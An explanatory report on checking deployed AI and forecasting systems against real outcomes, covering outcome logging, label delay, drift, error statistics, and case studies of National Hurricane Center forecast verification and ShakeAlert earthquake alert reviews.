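# Checking High-Stakes AI Against Real Outcomes After Every Event: Whether It Can Be Done

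## How an AI system's outputs are compared with what happened

Outcome comparison is a way of checking an AI system that is already in use. The organisation using it records the system's outputs, finds out later what happened, and compares the two. A weather service can do this with its storm forecasts, a bank with its credit scores, and a hospital with its alarms about patients. The method works the same way for statistical formulas and hand-written rules as for machine learning, where a program learns its behaviour from data.

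Comparing an AI system's outputs with what happened is still useful when the system was tested before release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that such tests mostly take place in controlled conditions and that models in real use do not always perform as they did in the tests. When a system's errors can cause deaths or destroy livelihoods, it is natural to want to check its outputs whenever the real outcome becomes known.

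An event is the real-world occurrence that an output concerns, such as a storm, a crash, a diagnosis or a default. Ground truth is whatever people accept as the correct answer or actual outcome when they score the output, and an outcome label is the recorded ground truth for one output. Whether an organisation can check every event depends less on the AI than on the setting in which it is used, and most of all on whether anyone learns the outcome.

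### From output to score

Suppose a river authority runs a model that forecasts, every six hours, whether the water at a certain town will pass flood level within a day. The authority has to store each forecast before the day is over, because anyone who reconstructs it later may use corrected rainfall data or a newer version of the model, and will know whether the water passed flood level. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), a paper on models that learn from a continuous stream of cases, applies a strict form of this rule. Each case waits in a queue until its label arrives, and the score then uses the prediction the model made when the case came in. If the model has changed in the meantime, it can make a new and perhaps better prediction for the waiting case, but the paper keeps this separate from the original. This separation matters to the river authority because nobody in the town acted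 on the later forecast.

The next step is to record the outcome, which here is a reading from a river gauge. The time between an output and its outcome label is called the label delay. An early reading may be provisional, so it is better to wait for the final one. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, starts scoring only when the actual figures are final under a written rule, because a low error against incomplete sales records can falsely suggest that a forecast is accurate.

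The authority must then match each reading to the right forecast. AWS's *Ingest Ground Truth labels and merge them with predictions*, from the manual for Amazon's machine-learning platform SageMaker, shows that this step is routine. Each stored prediction has a unique identifier, which either the customer supplies or the platform generates. The customer later uploads the outcomes under the same identifiers, and the platform joins the two sets. The outcome file carries the date the outcomes were collected, which can differ from the date of the prediction. The customer must make the identifiers match, which can be difficult in a large organisation because the outcome is often stored in another department's database, under a patient or claim number that the AI system never handled.

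Matching also requires deciding what counts as one case, since four forecasts a day may all concern the same flood. The authority might decide that a flood counts as caught if a warning went out at least twelve hours ahead, and that consecutive warnings count as one. It should write these rules down before looking at the results, because a generous rule chosen afterwards can improve almost any score.

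Evaluators mostly use two measures for yes-or-no outputs, sensitivity and precision. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system catches. If the river passed flood level 100 times and the model gave warning of 90, its sensitivity is 90%. Precision is the share of the system's alerts that are correct. If the model issued 150 warnings and a flood followed 90 of them, its precision is 60%. Neither measure is much use alone. For example, a model that warned every day would catch every flood, but most of its warnings would be false if floods were rare.

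Both figures are calculated only from outputs whose outcomes are known. Coverage is the share of all outputs that ever receive an outcome label. Four forecasts a day make 1,460 a year, and if the authority has usable gauge readings for 1,387 of them, coverage is 95%. The missing 5% will include the most important cases if the worst floods wash the gauge away.

Finally, somebody has to act on the score. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, lists the usual remedies: repairing the data, changing the settings, retraining the model or going back to an earlier version, and restricting what the system may do. In the approaches reviewed, software mostly detects the problem and sends the alert, while people still investigate. A programme can fail unnoticed at this stage. One participant in a NIST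 workshop found it unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. A river authority needs to agree a threshold in advance and name a person with the power to switch the model off.

### What the log has to hold

All of this depends on the entry that the organisation writes at the moment of output. A usable one holds at least:

- the input, or a pointer to a stored copy that nobody can overwrite;
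- the output in full, including any probability behind a yes or no;
- the version of the model and its settings, such as the alarm threshold;
- the time of the output and the period it refers to;
- what the user did with it: followed it, overrode it or never opened it;
- a key for matching the entry to an outcome later.

The log has to include the times the model gave no warning as well as the times it did. An authority that stores only its flood warnings can work out how often they were right, but it has no record of the floods the model missed. The log should also record the model's version, since otherwise the score can mix results from two models, one of which may no longer be in use. Engineers are most likely to forget to record the user's action, because it happens outside the software. Without it, nobody can tell whether a bad outcome happened because people followed the system or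 ignored it.

Storing a pointer to the input is sometimes better than storing a copy, since full inputs can contain medical or financial details. Rao and colleagues note the concern that monitoring may itself infringe privacy. The record can also be hard to trust, because the organisation that keeps the log often has an interest in the score. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes computing a digital fingerprint of each dataset, program and model file and storing it in a ledger that nobody can alter. Any later change to a file produces a different fingerprint. The same technique would work for log entries, though it would protect only what somebody had recorded.

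Recording outputs need not slow a system down. One security system in that review ran its monitoring separately from the model, so it could check its inputs for change while answering 2,300 requests a second, with a delay of about 50 milliseconds each. Participants in the NIST workshops reported trouble with logs scattered across many machines. Storing outputs is still an engineering task with known solutions, but comparing them with what happened also requires someone to have observed the outcome.

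### Uptime, drift and incident reports

Much of what organisations call monitoring uses no data on outcomes. Uptime monitoring checks that a system is running, answers quickly and returns no error messages. This is necessary, but it does not detect inaccurate answers. Naveed and colleagues note that a system can stay available and return technically valid answers while its accuracy falls.

Monitoring for drift comes closer to comparing outputs with what happened. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes, that can lower accuracy. Software can detect a change in the inputs without knowing the outcomes, by comparing this month's data with the data the model was trained on. But this comparison can miss a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. If builders pave over the fields upstream, the same rain will send more water down the river, and the model's forecasts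 will go wrong while its rainfall figures look normal. A very wet autumn, on the other hand, may shift every input without making the forecasts worse.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested a combination of label-free checks on about 590,000 card transactions from a public fraud dataset, with artificial drift added. The checks caught the drift in every monitoring window when the inputs had shifted, but never when only the link between inputs and fraud had changed. The perfect detection rate is probably due in part to the drift being artificial, but the missed detections would occur in any real system, since a check that looks only at inputs can't detect a change that leaves them the same. Fraudsters have good reason to exploit this by making their transactions look ordinary. Yet Naveed and colleagues found that only two of 94 sources monitored the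 relationship between inputs and outcomes as such, while changes in the inputs were among the things monitored most often.

Incident reports cover only outcomes that somebody noticed and chose, or had a duty, to report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives several hundred thousand reports a year of deaths, injuries and malfunctions that may involve a medical device. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, the page that describes the database, states that these reports alone cannot establish how often an event occurs or whether one device is worse than another. Many incidents go unreported, and nobody knows how often people used the device without trouble. Drug regulators' guidance also advises against calculating the frequency of a side effect from voluntary reports, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Such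 reports are useful for finding harms that no one had thought to log.

A weakness of outcome comparison is that it comes late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated an alarm that fires when a model's precision drops by more than 5% from its starting level. When labels took a week to arrive, the alarm lagged several steps behind the drift, and when they took a month, it never fired. The second result follows almost directly from the setup, since the simulation ran for 20 steps and the month's delay took up 18 of them. But a real organisation that replaces its model every few months is in much the same position. The delay is a good reason to monitor inputs in the meantime, provided that everyone treats a shift in them as a reason to investigate, as *Phorecaster365* does, and not as proof that accuracy has fallen.

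### How unsettled the practice is

There is no standard procedure for an organisation to adopt. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers, and the resulting report, NIST AI 800-4, appeared in March 2026. Rao and colleagues call best practices, validated methods and even common terminology "nascent". They sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Outcome comparison belongs under functionality, the question whether a system continues to work as intended. For that category the workshops and papers named a lack of good ground truth as a barrier, along with the difficulty of detecting drift and the burden of tracking results over long periods. Participants also asked whether anyone had established a baseline in the first place. (Money and qualified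 staff came up as obstacles to monitoring of every kind.)

The NIST report leaves open how often to monitor. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others wondered whether monitoring should follow a fixed schedule or be triggered by events. NIST collected and sorted what practitioners said, so the report is good evidence that they disagree, but it can't reliably show how common each difficulty is. It also focuses mainly on generative AI, where an output is often a paragraph of text and the outcome may be hard even to define.

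*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Of the 78 monitoring approaches and tools that Naveed and colleagues examined, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had been evaluated in offline or controlled tests, and nine had been evaluated in live production. Most of the 45 were vendors' websites, so the figure partly reflects where the reviewers looked. Even so, a buyer of monitoring software will seldom find published evidence that it works in practice.

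### Six questions for any system

Whether an organisation can compare outputs with outcomes after every event comes down to six questions.

1. Is the outcome observable for every output? A river gauge gives a reading whether or not the model gave a warning. Many systems have only selective labels, outcomes seen just for the cases in which the system or its user decided a certain way, as when a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

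2. How soon does the outcome arrive? Solozobov calls the wait a "blind period". In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers notice a strange charge. In clinical prediction it can last months or years, by which time the hospital may be running another model.

3. Who decides what the outcome was? An instrument may settle it, or a court, or a panel of doctors who disagree. Often the organisation falls back on a surrogate label, a cheaper stand-in such as a radiologist's report or another model's verdict, and then the score measures agreement with the stand-in, errors included. It matters too whether the person who decides has already seen the system's output.

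4. Did the output change the outcome? If the authority opens a sluice after a warning and the town stays dry, the log will show a false alarm. This is a feedback effect, a change in the outcome caused by people acting on the output, and it can make a useful system look bad. Naveed and colleagues include it in their description of missing ground truth, where labels "arrive late, never, or are removed by corrective action".

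5. How many events are needed? The answer depends on what the organisation wants to claim, and it is usually larger than people expect.

6. What does each label cost? A gauge reading costs next to nothing once the gauge is there, while a specialist's review costs a specialist's time. Where labels are dear, the organisation can turn to sampled checking, which means finding the outcome for a random part of the outputs instead of all of them.

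A bad answer to one question can make the comparison useless, even if the other answers are good. For example, fast, free labels are little help if they exist only for cases in which the system raised an alarm.

### How many events it takes

A sensitivity measured on few cases is a rough estimate. If the cases are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of real cases. For a system that caught 90 of 100 floods, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or about 0.06, so the true sensitivity could plausibly lie between 84% and 96%. Halving the margin would take four times as many floods.

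The simple formula behaves badly just where high-stakes systems tend to sit, at small numbers and high success rates. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that its intervals contain the true value less often than the promised 95%. A better choice is the Wilson interval, which *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) recommends for sensitivity and precision alike. With z = 1.96 it runs from the lower to the upper value of

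(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 90 out of 100, Wilson's range is 83% to 94%, only slightly different from the simple formula's. For nine out of ten, the difference is large. Wilson's range is 60% to 98%, while the simple formula gives an impossible upper limit above 100%.

Safety claims are also often based on the fact that nothing has gone wrong so far. If each event independently has the same chance p of failure, the chance of seeing no failure in n events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, since a higher failure rate would very probably have produced at least one failure. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So 100 events without failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to deliberate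 attempts to provoke harmful behaviour and finds that ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 trials without harm.

| Independent cases | Plausible range if the system caught 90% | Upper bound on the failure rate if none failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% to 98% | 26% |
| 30 | 74% to 97% | 10% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 0.3% |

The bound assumes that every failure would have been detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends first asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm whenever it reports none. If an organisation notices only half of its system's failures, the bound doubles, so 300 events with no observed failures support a claim that the failure rate is below 2%, rather than below 1%.

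A bank with millions of transactions can reach these numbers more easily than the river authority can. A town that floods twice a year would take fifty years to supply 100 floods, and no model will stay in service that long. The authority could pool results from twenty towns, but one storm may flood ten of them on the same night, and those ten results are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. *Performance metrics in machine learning* handles the same problem in repeated recordings of one person by treating the person as the unit, and the authority would treat the storm as the unit in the same way.

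Checking after every event also produces more false alarms, because an ordinary 95% interval is made for a single look at the data. An authority that recalculates it after each flood, and reacts the first time the result falls outside the acceptable range, will raise false alarms far more often than one time in twenty. Confidence sequences are intervals that stay valid however often someone looks, and Solozobov points to them as a tool for this kind of monitoring. They are wider than ordinary intervals at any given time, so an organisation that checks constantly needs more events to reach the same certainty.

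One event reveals almost nothing about a system's error rate, but it can be enough to prove that a fault exists. By the same reasoning as above, a single success is compatible with any failure rate up to 95%, and a single failure with any rate from 5% upwards. If, for example, the town floods without warning, the authority may find in the log that the model had been reading a dead rain gauge as zero rainfall, and can repair the fault the same day. It can also search the log for every other forecast that used the dead gauge, including those on dry days, when the error did no harm and nobody had reason to notice it.

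## Hurricane forecasts: every forecast is scored

Hurricane forecasting comes about as close as any field to checking every output. Whenever a hurricane or a weaker storm of the same kind is active in the Atlantic or the eastern North Pacific, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes a forecast every six hours. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its highest sustained wind 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours ahead. After the season, NHC compares these forecasts with the "best track", a reconstruction of each storm's path and strength.

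Human forecasters write the official forecast after consulting many computer models, and NHC logs and scores the models' forecasts too. Most of these models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere or apply statistics from past storms. In 2025 NHC also began to use AI models, which learn from decades of weather data how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. NHC could score them in the same way from their first season.

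### From forecast to error

The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* explains that the center's analysts make the best track by going back over all the data on a storm and choosing one representative position and wind speed for every six hours. The track error is the shortest distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast position and the best-track position for the same hour. The intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds. People's response to a forecast does not change the outcome it is scored against, since evacuating a city does not move the storm.

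NHC keeps its forecasts in one set of files and the best tracks in another, and the two can be matched by storm and hour. The forecast files go back to 1954. When forecasters issued a special forecast between two scheduled ones, it used to overwrite the original. Since 2005 NHC has kept the original and scored that.

Some model forecasts arrive too late for forecasters to use, so NHC scores each model only on what forecasters could have had at the time. The main American global model takes so long to run that its results from noon data arrive at about 4 p.m., an hour after the official forecast goes out. NHC therefore takes the model's previous run, shifts it to match the storm's current position and strength, and scores the shifted version. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), NHC's account of the 2025 season, uses these adjusted forecasts throughout.

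### Why NHC measures skill as well as error

Some storms are much easier to forecast than others, so a small error may only mean that the storm moved in a straight line. NHC corrects for this by comparing each forecast with a very simple one:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track forecasts is a statistical model called CLIPER5, which uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but no data on the present state of the atmosphere. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the official 48-hour forecast was off by 53.4 nautical miles on average (a nautical mile is 1.85 km), while CLIPER5 was off by 190.6. The official forecast's skill was therefore 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72%. Skill is zero when a forecast is only as accurate as the baseline, and negative when it is less accurate.

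The correction changed how 2025 looked. The official 48-hour wind forecast had an average error of 13.7 knots, 37% above the average of the previous five years, and NHC missed its government performance target of 10 knots. But the baseline for wind did 40% worse than usual, because an unusually large share of the forecasts involved rapid intensification, a gain of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Skill rose slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%, although the raw errors alone would have suggested that the forecasters were getting worse.

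Critics have argued that these baselines measure difficulty poorly. Cangialosi and colleagues respond with an unpublished NHC study of 1990 to 2009. In that study, CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track errors at 24 hours, but only 23% at 120 hours. The correction for difficulty is therefore rather weak for five-day forecasts, and they consider it even less useful for a single storm.

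### The 2025 season

NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025. The mean track error grew from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at 120 hours.

When NHC compares models with each other, it uses only the cases for which every model in the comparison produced a forecast. Otherwise a model could look good simply by being unavailable during the hard storms. A model must also have been available at least two-thirds of the time to be included. The average track errors in nautical miles, from Cangialosi and colleagues, were:

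| Hours ahead | Official forecast | Google DeepMind | European physics model | CLIPER5 baseline | Shared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 41.0 | 193 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 | 88.8 | 170 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 191.0 | 135 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 293.5 | 103 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 126.2 | 377.2 | 78 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 428.8 | 59 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's AI model as slightly ahead of the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. At 48 hours, the lead looks slight when measured by skill, at 78% against 74%, but the model's error in distance was 16% smaller. In the eastern Pacific, the model led from 48 to 120 hours, and its error at 96 hours was 27% smaller than the official forecast's.

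DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms, so the comparison leaves them out. The official 48-hour error averaged 53.4 nautical miles over all 148 cases and 49.2 over the 135 shared ones, which implies an average of about 97 in the 13 excluded cases. DeepMind's model might have done well on those too, but the table doesn't show whether it would have. The shared-case rule is fair to the models only in the sense that it scores them all on the same cases, which can be easier than the season as a whole.

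*Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) uses a different rule. When a model loses track of a storm, the paper fills the gap with a forecast that the storm will stay where it was, at the same strength. Every model is then scored on every case, and losing a storm counts against it. This rule would be harsh on a model that was not yet running, but it makes sense for one that was running and failed to find the storm.

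DeepMind's earlier tests agreed with the live results. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024 after training it only on earlier years. Its average five-day track error was 230 km, against 370 km for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes the gain as about an extra day of warning. A live season is still the better test because developers cannot tune a model to storms that have not formed yet.

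NHC's official forecast beat every individual model in 2024, according to KIVI's *National Hurricane Center says 2024 forecast tracks broke records for accuracy*. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett still called it more skilful than any single model. Because NHC publishes its scores, outsiders can check and correct such claims. Hogsett's holds for the models that ran throughout 2023 to 2025, but NHC's table contradicts it for Atlantic tracks in 2025.

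A season is also a small sample. The 135 shared cases at 48 hours come from about eleven storms, so a single storm can shift the average. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that Hurricane Melissa alone raised the main American model's average Atlantic track error by roughly 20% to 30% in forecasts four to seven days ahead.

### Provisional results for 2026

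James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiles provisional scores during the season. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, through 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its five-day track error was as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's. On intensity, it was about level with the official forecast, and HCCA, a blend that weights several models by their past performance and corrects their known biases, performed best.

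Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, in early October as a Category 2 storm. A week later, Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, published an analysis by the weather company HurriLab that scored the forecasts. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, and its predicted location was the most accurate. The European and American weather centres' physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day too late. The two centres' AI ensembles predicted the track much better than their physics-based ones, but not as well as DeepMind's model.

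NHC's blended forecast predicted Isaias's intensity better than DeepMind's model did, NHC director Michael Brennan told Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. Isaias is only one storm, though, and Hogsett had warned before the season against judging a new tool by its success or failure in a single storm.

The people scoring DeepMind's model are not entirely independent of it. Hogsett, who has since left NHC and founded HurriLab, co-wrote DeepMind's paper on the model with Franklin, two authors of NHC's 2025 report, and others. This is less worrying because NHC's forecasts and best tracks are public, so a rival can recalculate the scores.

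### Good on track, no skill on wind

The European Centre runs an AI model called AIFS alongside its physics-based one. In 2025, AIFS had lower track errors than NHC's official forecast across the Atlantic and Pacific, according to scores from Franklin and Mark DeMaria that Local 10 published. Its wind forecasts showed no skill. Someone who checked only its track scores would have thought it was one of the best hurricane models in the world.

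Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, found that the model's average wind error in the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025 was 35.3 knots, compared with 10.7 knots for the official forecast. When overestimates and underestimates were allowed to cancel out, the average was still −35.3 knots, so practically every forecast must have been too weak. During rapid intensification, when people on the coast most need an accurate forecast, the average error was 71 knots.

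Part of the cause is the model's grid, whose points are about 28 km apart, too coarse for the small core where a hurricane's strongest winds blow. The training method also contributes, because it favours smooth forecasts that blur the peak winds. DeepMind avoided this by training its model directly on the recorded winds of nearly 5,000 past storms as well as on global weather data.

The error was so regular that it could be corrected. Allen and colleagues trained a second, smaller model on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict AIFS's intensity errors. On the 2025 storms, which they had held back from training, the correction reduced the average error in the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific to 11.0 knots. An AI coding agent, Claude Fable 5, designed and built the system in a few hours under the direction of one scientist. It could work that quickly because the past forecasts and the right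 answers were already available.

This test used past storms, and results may be worse in a live season. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026), the European Centre's own account, still listed a real-time version and a stress test as next steps in August 2026. The weakness also extends beyond one model's first version. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that the AI models it tested still forecast winds that were too weak after their developers had adjusted them for live use.

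### What the scores leave out

The best track is partly a matter of judgement. Cangialosi and colleagues call it a "subjectively smoothed" history, because analysts deliberately remove wobbles too brief for a six-hourly record. They may know exactly where a hurricane's eye was at noon and still put the best track five to ten miles away, if that position didn't represent the storm's general path. That difference is small next to a five-day forecast error of 162 nautical miles, but it's a substantial part of a 12-hour error of 20, so two models whose 12-hour errors differ by one nautical mile are practically tied.

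NHC also writes both the forecast and the best track. There is no sign that analysts bend the track towards the forecast, and the errors at longer ranges are too large to hide. Still, an auditor designing the system from scratch would probably want different people to do the two jobs. The extent of a storm's winds is the hardest thing to judge, and Cangialosi and colleagues say the data over much of the Atlantic are often insufficient to check it comprehensively.

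NHC does not score every projection in a forecast. A projection counts only if the best track classes the system as a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the hour the projection covers. Of the 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, NHC could score 215 at 12 hours and only 64 at 120 hours. Most of this drop is harmless because many storms do not last five days. But if forecasters expect a storm to last five days and it falls apart after three, the five-day projection is wrong and still drops out of the average. If they expect a storm to dissipate before then and it lasts, they have given no five-day position to score.

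NHC fills part of this gap by separately checking its forecasts of whether storms will form. In 2025 it issued 664 Atlantic forecasts of the chance that an area of disturbed weather would become a tropical cyclone, and compared them with the best track. Storms generally formed about as often as the two-day forecasts predicted. When forecasters gave a low seven-day chance, storms formed more often than predicted. Because the forecasts include areas where no storm formed, this check can expose false alarms as well as misses.

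Average error is also a poor measure of how much a forecast jumps around. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the lowest track error, but its early forecasts swung back and forth while NHC's moved gradually east. Franklin thought NHC's forecast had settled on the right track sooner. An emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate an island may reasonably prefer the steadier forecast, even if it is somewhat less accurate. NHC now measures consistency separately, by how much a forecast changes from one cycle to the next.

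The final scores also take months to arrive. Hurricane Erick struck Mexico in June 2025, but NHC did not take the data for its final scores until 11 February 2026, and the report is dated 30 March, more than nine months after a storm whose rough path was known within hours. AI models change faster than this. DeepMind updated the part of its system that follows storms mid-season, in September 2025, so the year's average mixes two versions. By the time the report came out, the system's developers were preparing a much larger ensemble for 2026. The quick scores are therefore the ones that help developers, and Brennan's team gives Google regular feedback.

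NHC uses the slow scores to draw the cone on its public maps. It sets the cone's width so that two-thirds of its official forecast errors from the past five years fall inside. For 2026, the Atlantic cone's 48-hour circle shrank from 67 to 62 nautical miles. A mistake in these figures would mislead millions of people about where a storm might go, so it is worth waiting for the final data.

### Who pays for the ground truth

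Tracking a storm across an ocean takes satellites, reconnaissance aircraft and trained analysts, all of which are expensive. NHC's verification report gives no separate cost for ground truth, and any such figure would be somewhat arbitrary, because forecasters also need the satellites and flights to locate the storm and to give their models a starting point. By the time a forecast is due for scoring, the government has already paid for nearly everything that shows whether it was right. The main remaining cost is analysts' time to review each storm and compile the results.

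Once a best track exists, sharing it with another user also costs almost nothing. NHC's *Forecast Verification* pages offer the individual errors of official Atlantic forecasts since 1970 in a 6-megabyte text file. The international archive of best tracks takes up about 10 megabytes in the form DeepMind used, compared with some 20 terabytes of general weather data. DeepMind and the team that corrected the European model both trained on that archive and tested against it, without having to send out an aircraft.

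This ground truth is free only as long as someone funds the observations for other reasons. Cangialosi and colleagues believe that forecasts are more accurate when US coastal warnings are in force partly because more aircraft are flying then. If the government cut the flights, forecasts would probably get worse, and the best track would become less certain, which would make the decline harder to measure. Local 10 reports an estimate by NHC's parent agency that the AI version of its global model uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based version, but even an AI forecast made in minutes on a laptop can't be scored unless someone observes where the storm went.

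## Earthquake alerts: a review after each event

Seismologists can check an earthquake alert about as reliably as forecasters can check a hurricane track, because seismometers record ground movement whether or not anyone sent a warning. They can also start sooner, since a first estimate of an earthquake's location and size is ready within minutes, while the final score of a hurricane forecast takes months.

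An earthquake early warning is sent after the earthquake has started, so it is not a prediction. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), the Google researcher Mostafa Mousavi explains that the first waves from a breaking fault travel fast and usually do less damage than the later ones. A warning system detects these first waves near the source, estimates the earthquake's size and location, and alerts people further away before the stronger waves arrive. People may get a few seconds of warning, or a minute or two if they are far from the source.

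The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs one such system, ShakeAlert, for California, Oregon and Washington, using dedicated seismic stations. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses the motion sensors in ordinary phones and works in nearly 100 countries. Both depend mainly on hand-written signal-processing rules rather than machine learning, though Google was adding AI models in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*.

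Both systems have to estimate magnitude and intensity. Magnitude is the size of the whole earthquake, and an increase of one means about 32 times as much energy. Intensity is how strongly the ground shakes at one place. On the Modified Mercalli scale, many people don't notice shaking of intensity 3, and damage begins at around 6.

### ShakeAlert's summaries

Whenever ShakeAlert estimates a magnitude of 3.5 or more, software produces a summary of the system's performance. According to USGS's *Post ShakeAlert Message Summaries*, the summary covers the accuracy of the estimated location, magnitude and shaking, the warning time for selected nearby cities, and the number of stations that contributed. People review summaries for magnitude 4.0 and above before they go on the main USGS earthquake website. The smaller earthquakes serve to test the software, and generally nobody checks their summaries.

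After a magnitude 3.8 earthquake off Fortuna, California, in December 2024, USGS (2024) produced an automatic summary, marked as provisional, in just over five minutes. The warning times in these summaries exclude the time apps and phone networks take to deliver an alert. The summaries also cover only earthquakes that ShakeAlert detected, so anyone looking for earthquakes it missed has to start from the national earthquake catalogue.

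As with hurricanes, most of the cost is probably for the observing network, which has to run anyway. *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role* (Rowan, 2022) cites a 2018 USGS estimate that ShakeAlert would initially cost about $40 million a year to operate and maintain. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) reports that Congress specified $28.6 million for earthquake early warning in the 2024 financial year. Neither figure separates the cost of checking alerts from the cost of sending them.

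### "False" alerts for real earthquakes

*Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compares the system's output with the earthquake catalogue for October 2019 to September 2023. ShakeAlert created 95 event records with an estimated magnitude of at least 4.5, the threshold for public alerts. Its internal rule labels an event false if the catalogue has no earthquake within 100 km and 30 seconds of it.

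Seven of the 95 events were false by this rule. Six were real earthquakes that the system had put in the wrong place, and one was not an earthquake. Most of the misplaced earthquakes were at the edges of the network, where the stations tend to lie on one side of an earthquake and locate it poorly.

ShakeAlert's precision was therefore 93% under the matching rule and 99% if any real earthquake counts. The 99% figure is the right one for judging whether the software reports earthquakes that didn't happen. The 93% figure is more relevant to residents, because an alert centred more than 100 km from the earthquake may go to the wrong towns. A badly located earthquake can also count twice, as a false alert in one place and a miss in another. Lux and colleagues labelled three detected earthquakes as missed because ShakeAlert's estimated locations were so far off, and found four more in the catalogue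 for which it had produced no solution.

Calculating an error rate requires an agreed count of alerts, and the published counts differ. Rowan counts 51 public alerts by the end of 2021, while the Congressional Research Service's later report gives 41 for a period ending in September 2023. A running total can't shrink, so the two reports must be counting different things. Both figures are far below the "more than 170 real alerts" claimed in December 2025 by the operators of MyShake, a phone app that delivers ShakeAlert warnings. Different thresholds may explain part of the gap, since MyShake sends alerts from magnitude 4.5 and the government's wireless system from 5.0.

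### Alerts that came late or never

USGS knows when it published a message, but its partners deliver the alerts, so it does not know who received one or when. Its public questionnaire, "Did You Feel It?", where people report the shaking they felt, helps it find out. Goltz, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a companion questionnaire for "Did You Feel It?"*, added questions for places where an alert may have gone out.

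Saunders and Wald (2025), in *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance*, examined the answers for six California earthquakes. Many people reported less warning than the alert's publication time implied, or said the alert came late or not at all. Saunders and Wald conclude that delivery delays are substantial and vary widely. They also found that a good magnitude estimate did not guarantee a good estimate of the shaking, which determines who should take cover.

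These reports come from volunteers, most of whom skip the extra questions about early warning. *The December 5, 2024 Offshore Cape Mendocino Earthquake* (Goltz, 2025) records 16,825 reports of shaking from the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off California, but only 1,808 valid answers about early warning. The answers can't give a reliable rate of missed alerts, but a few hundred may be enough to show that people are missing alerts that the official summary would count as timely.

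### The false alert in Nevada

On 4 December 2025, people as far away as San Francisco received an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. No earthquake had occurred, and USGS soon cancelled the alert. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, called it the first "through and through" false alert, in KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by 'Something Out in the Field'*. He was referring to alerts delivered to the public. Lux and colleagues, who counted events in the software, had already found one that was not an earthquake.

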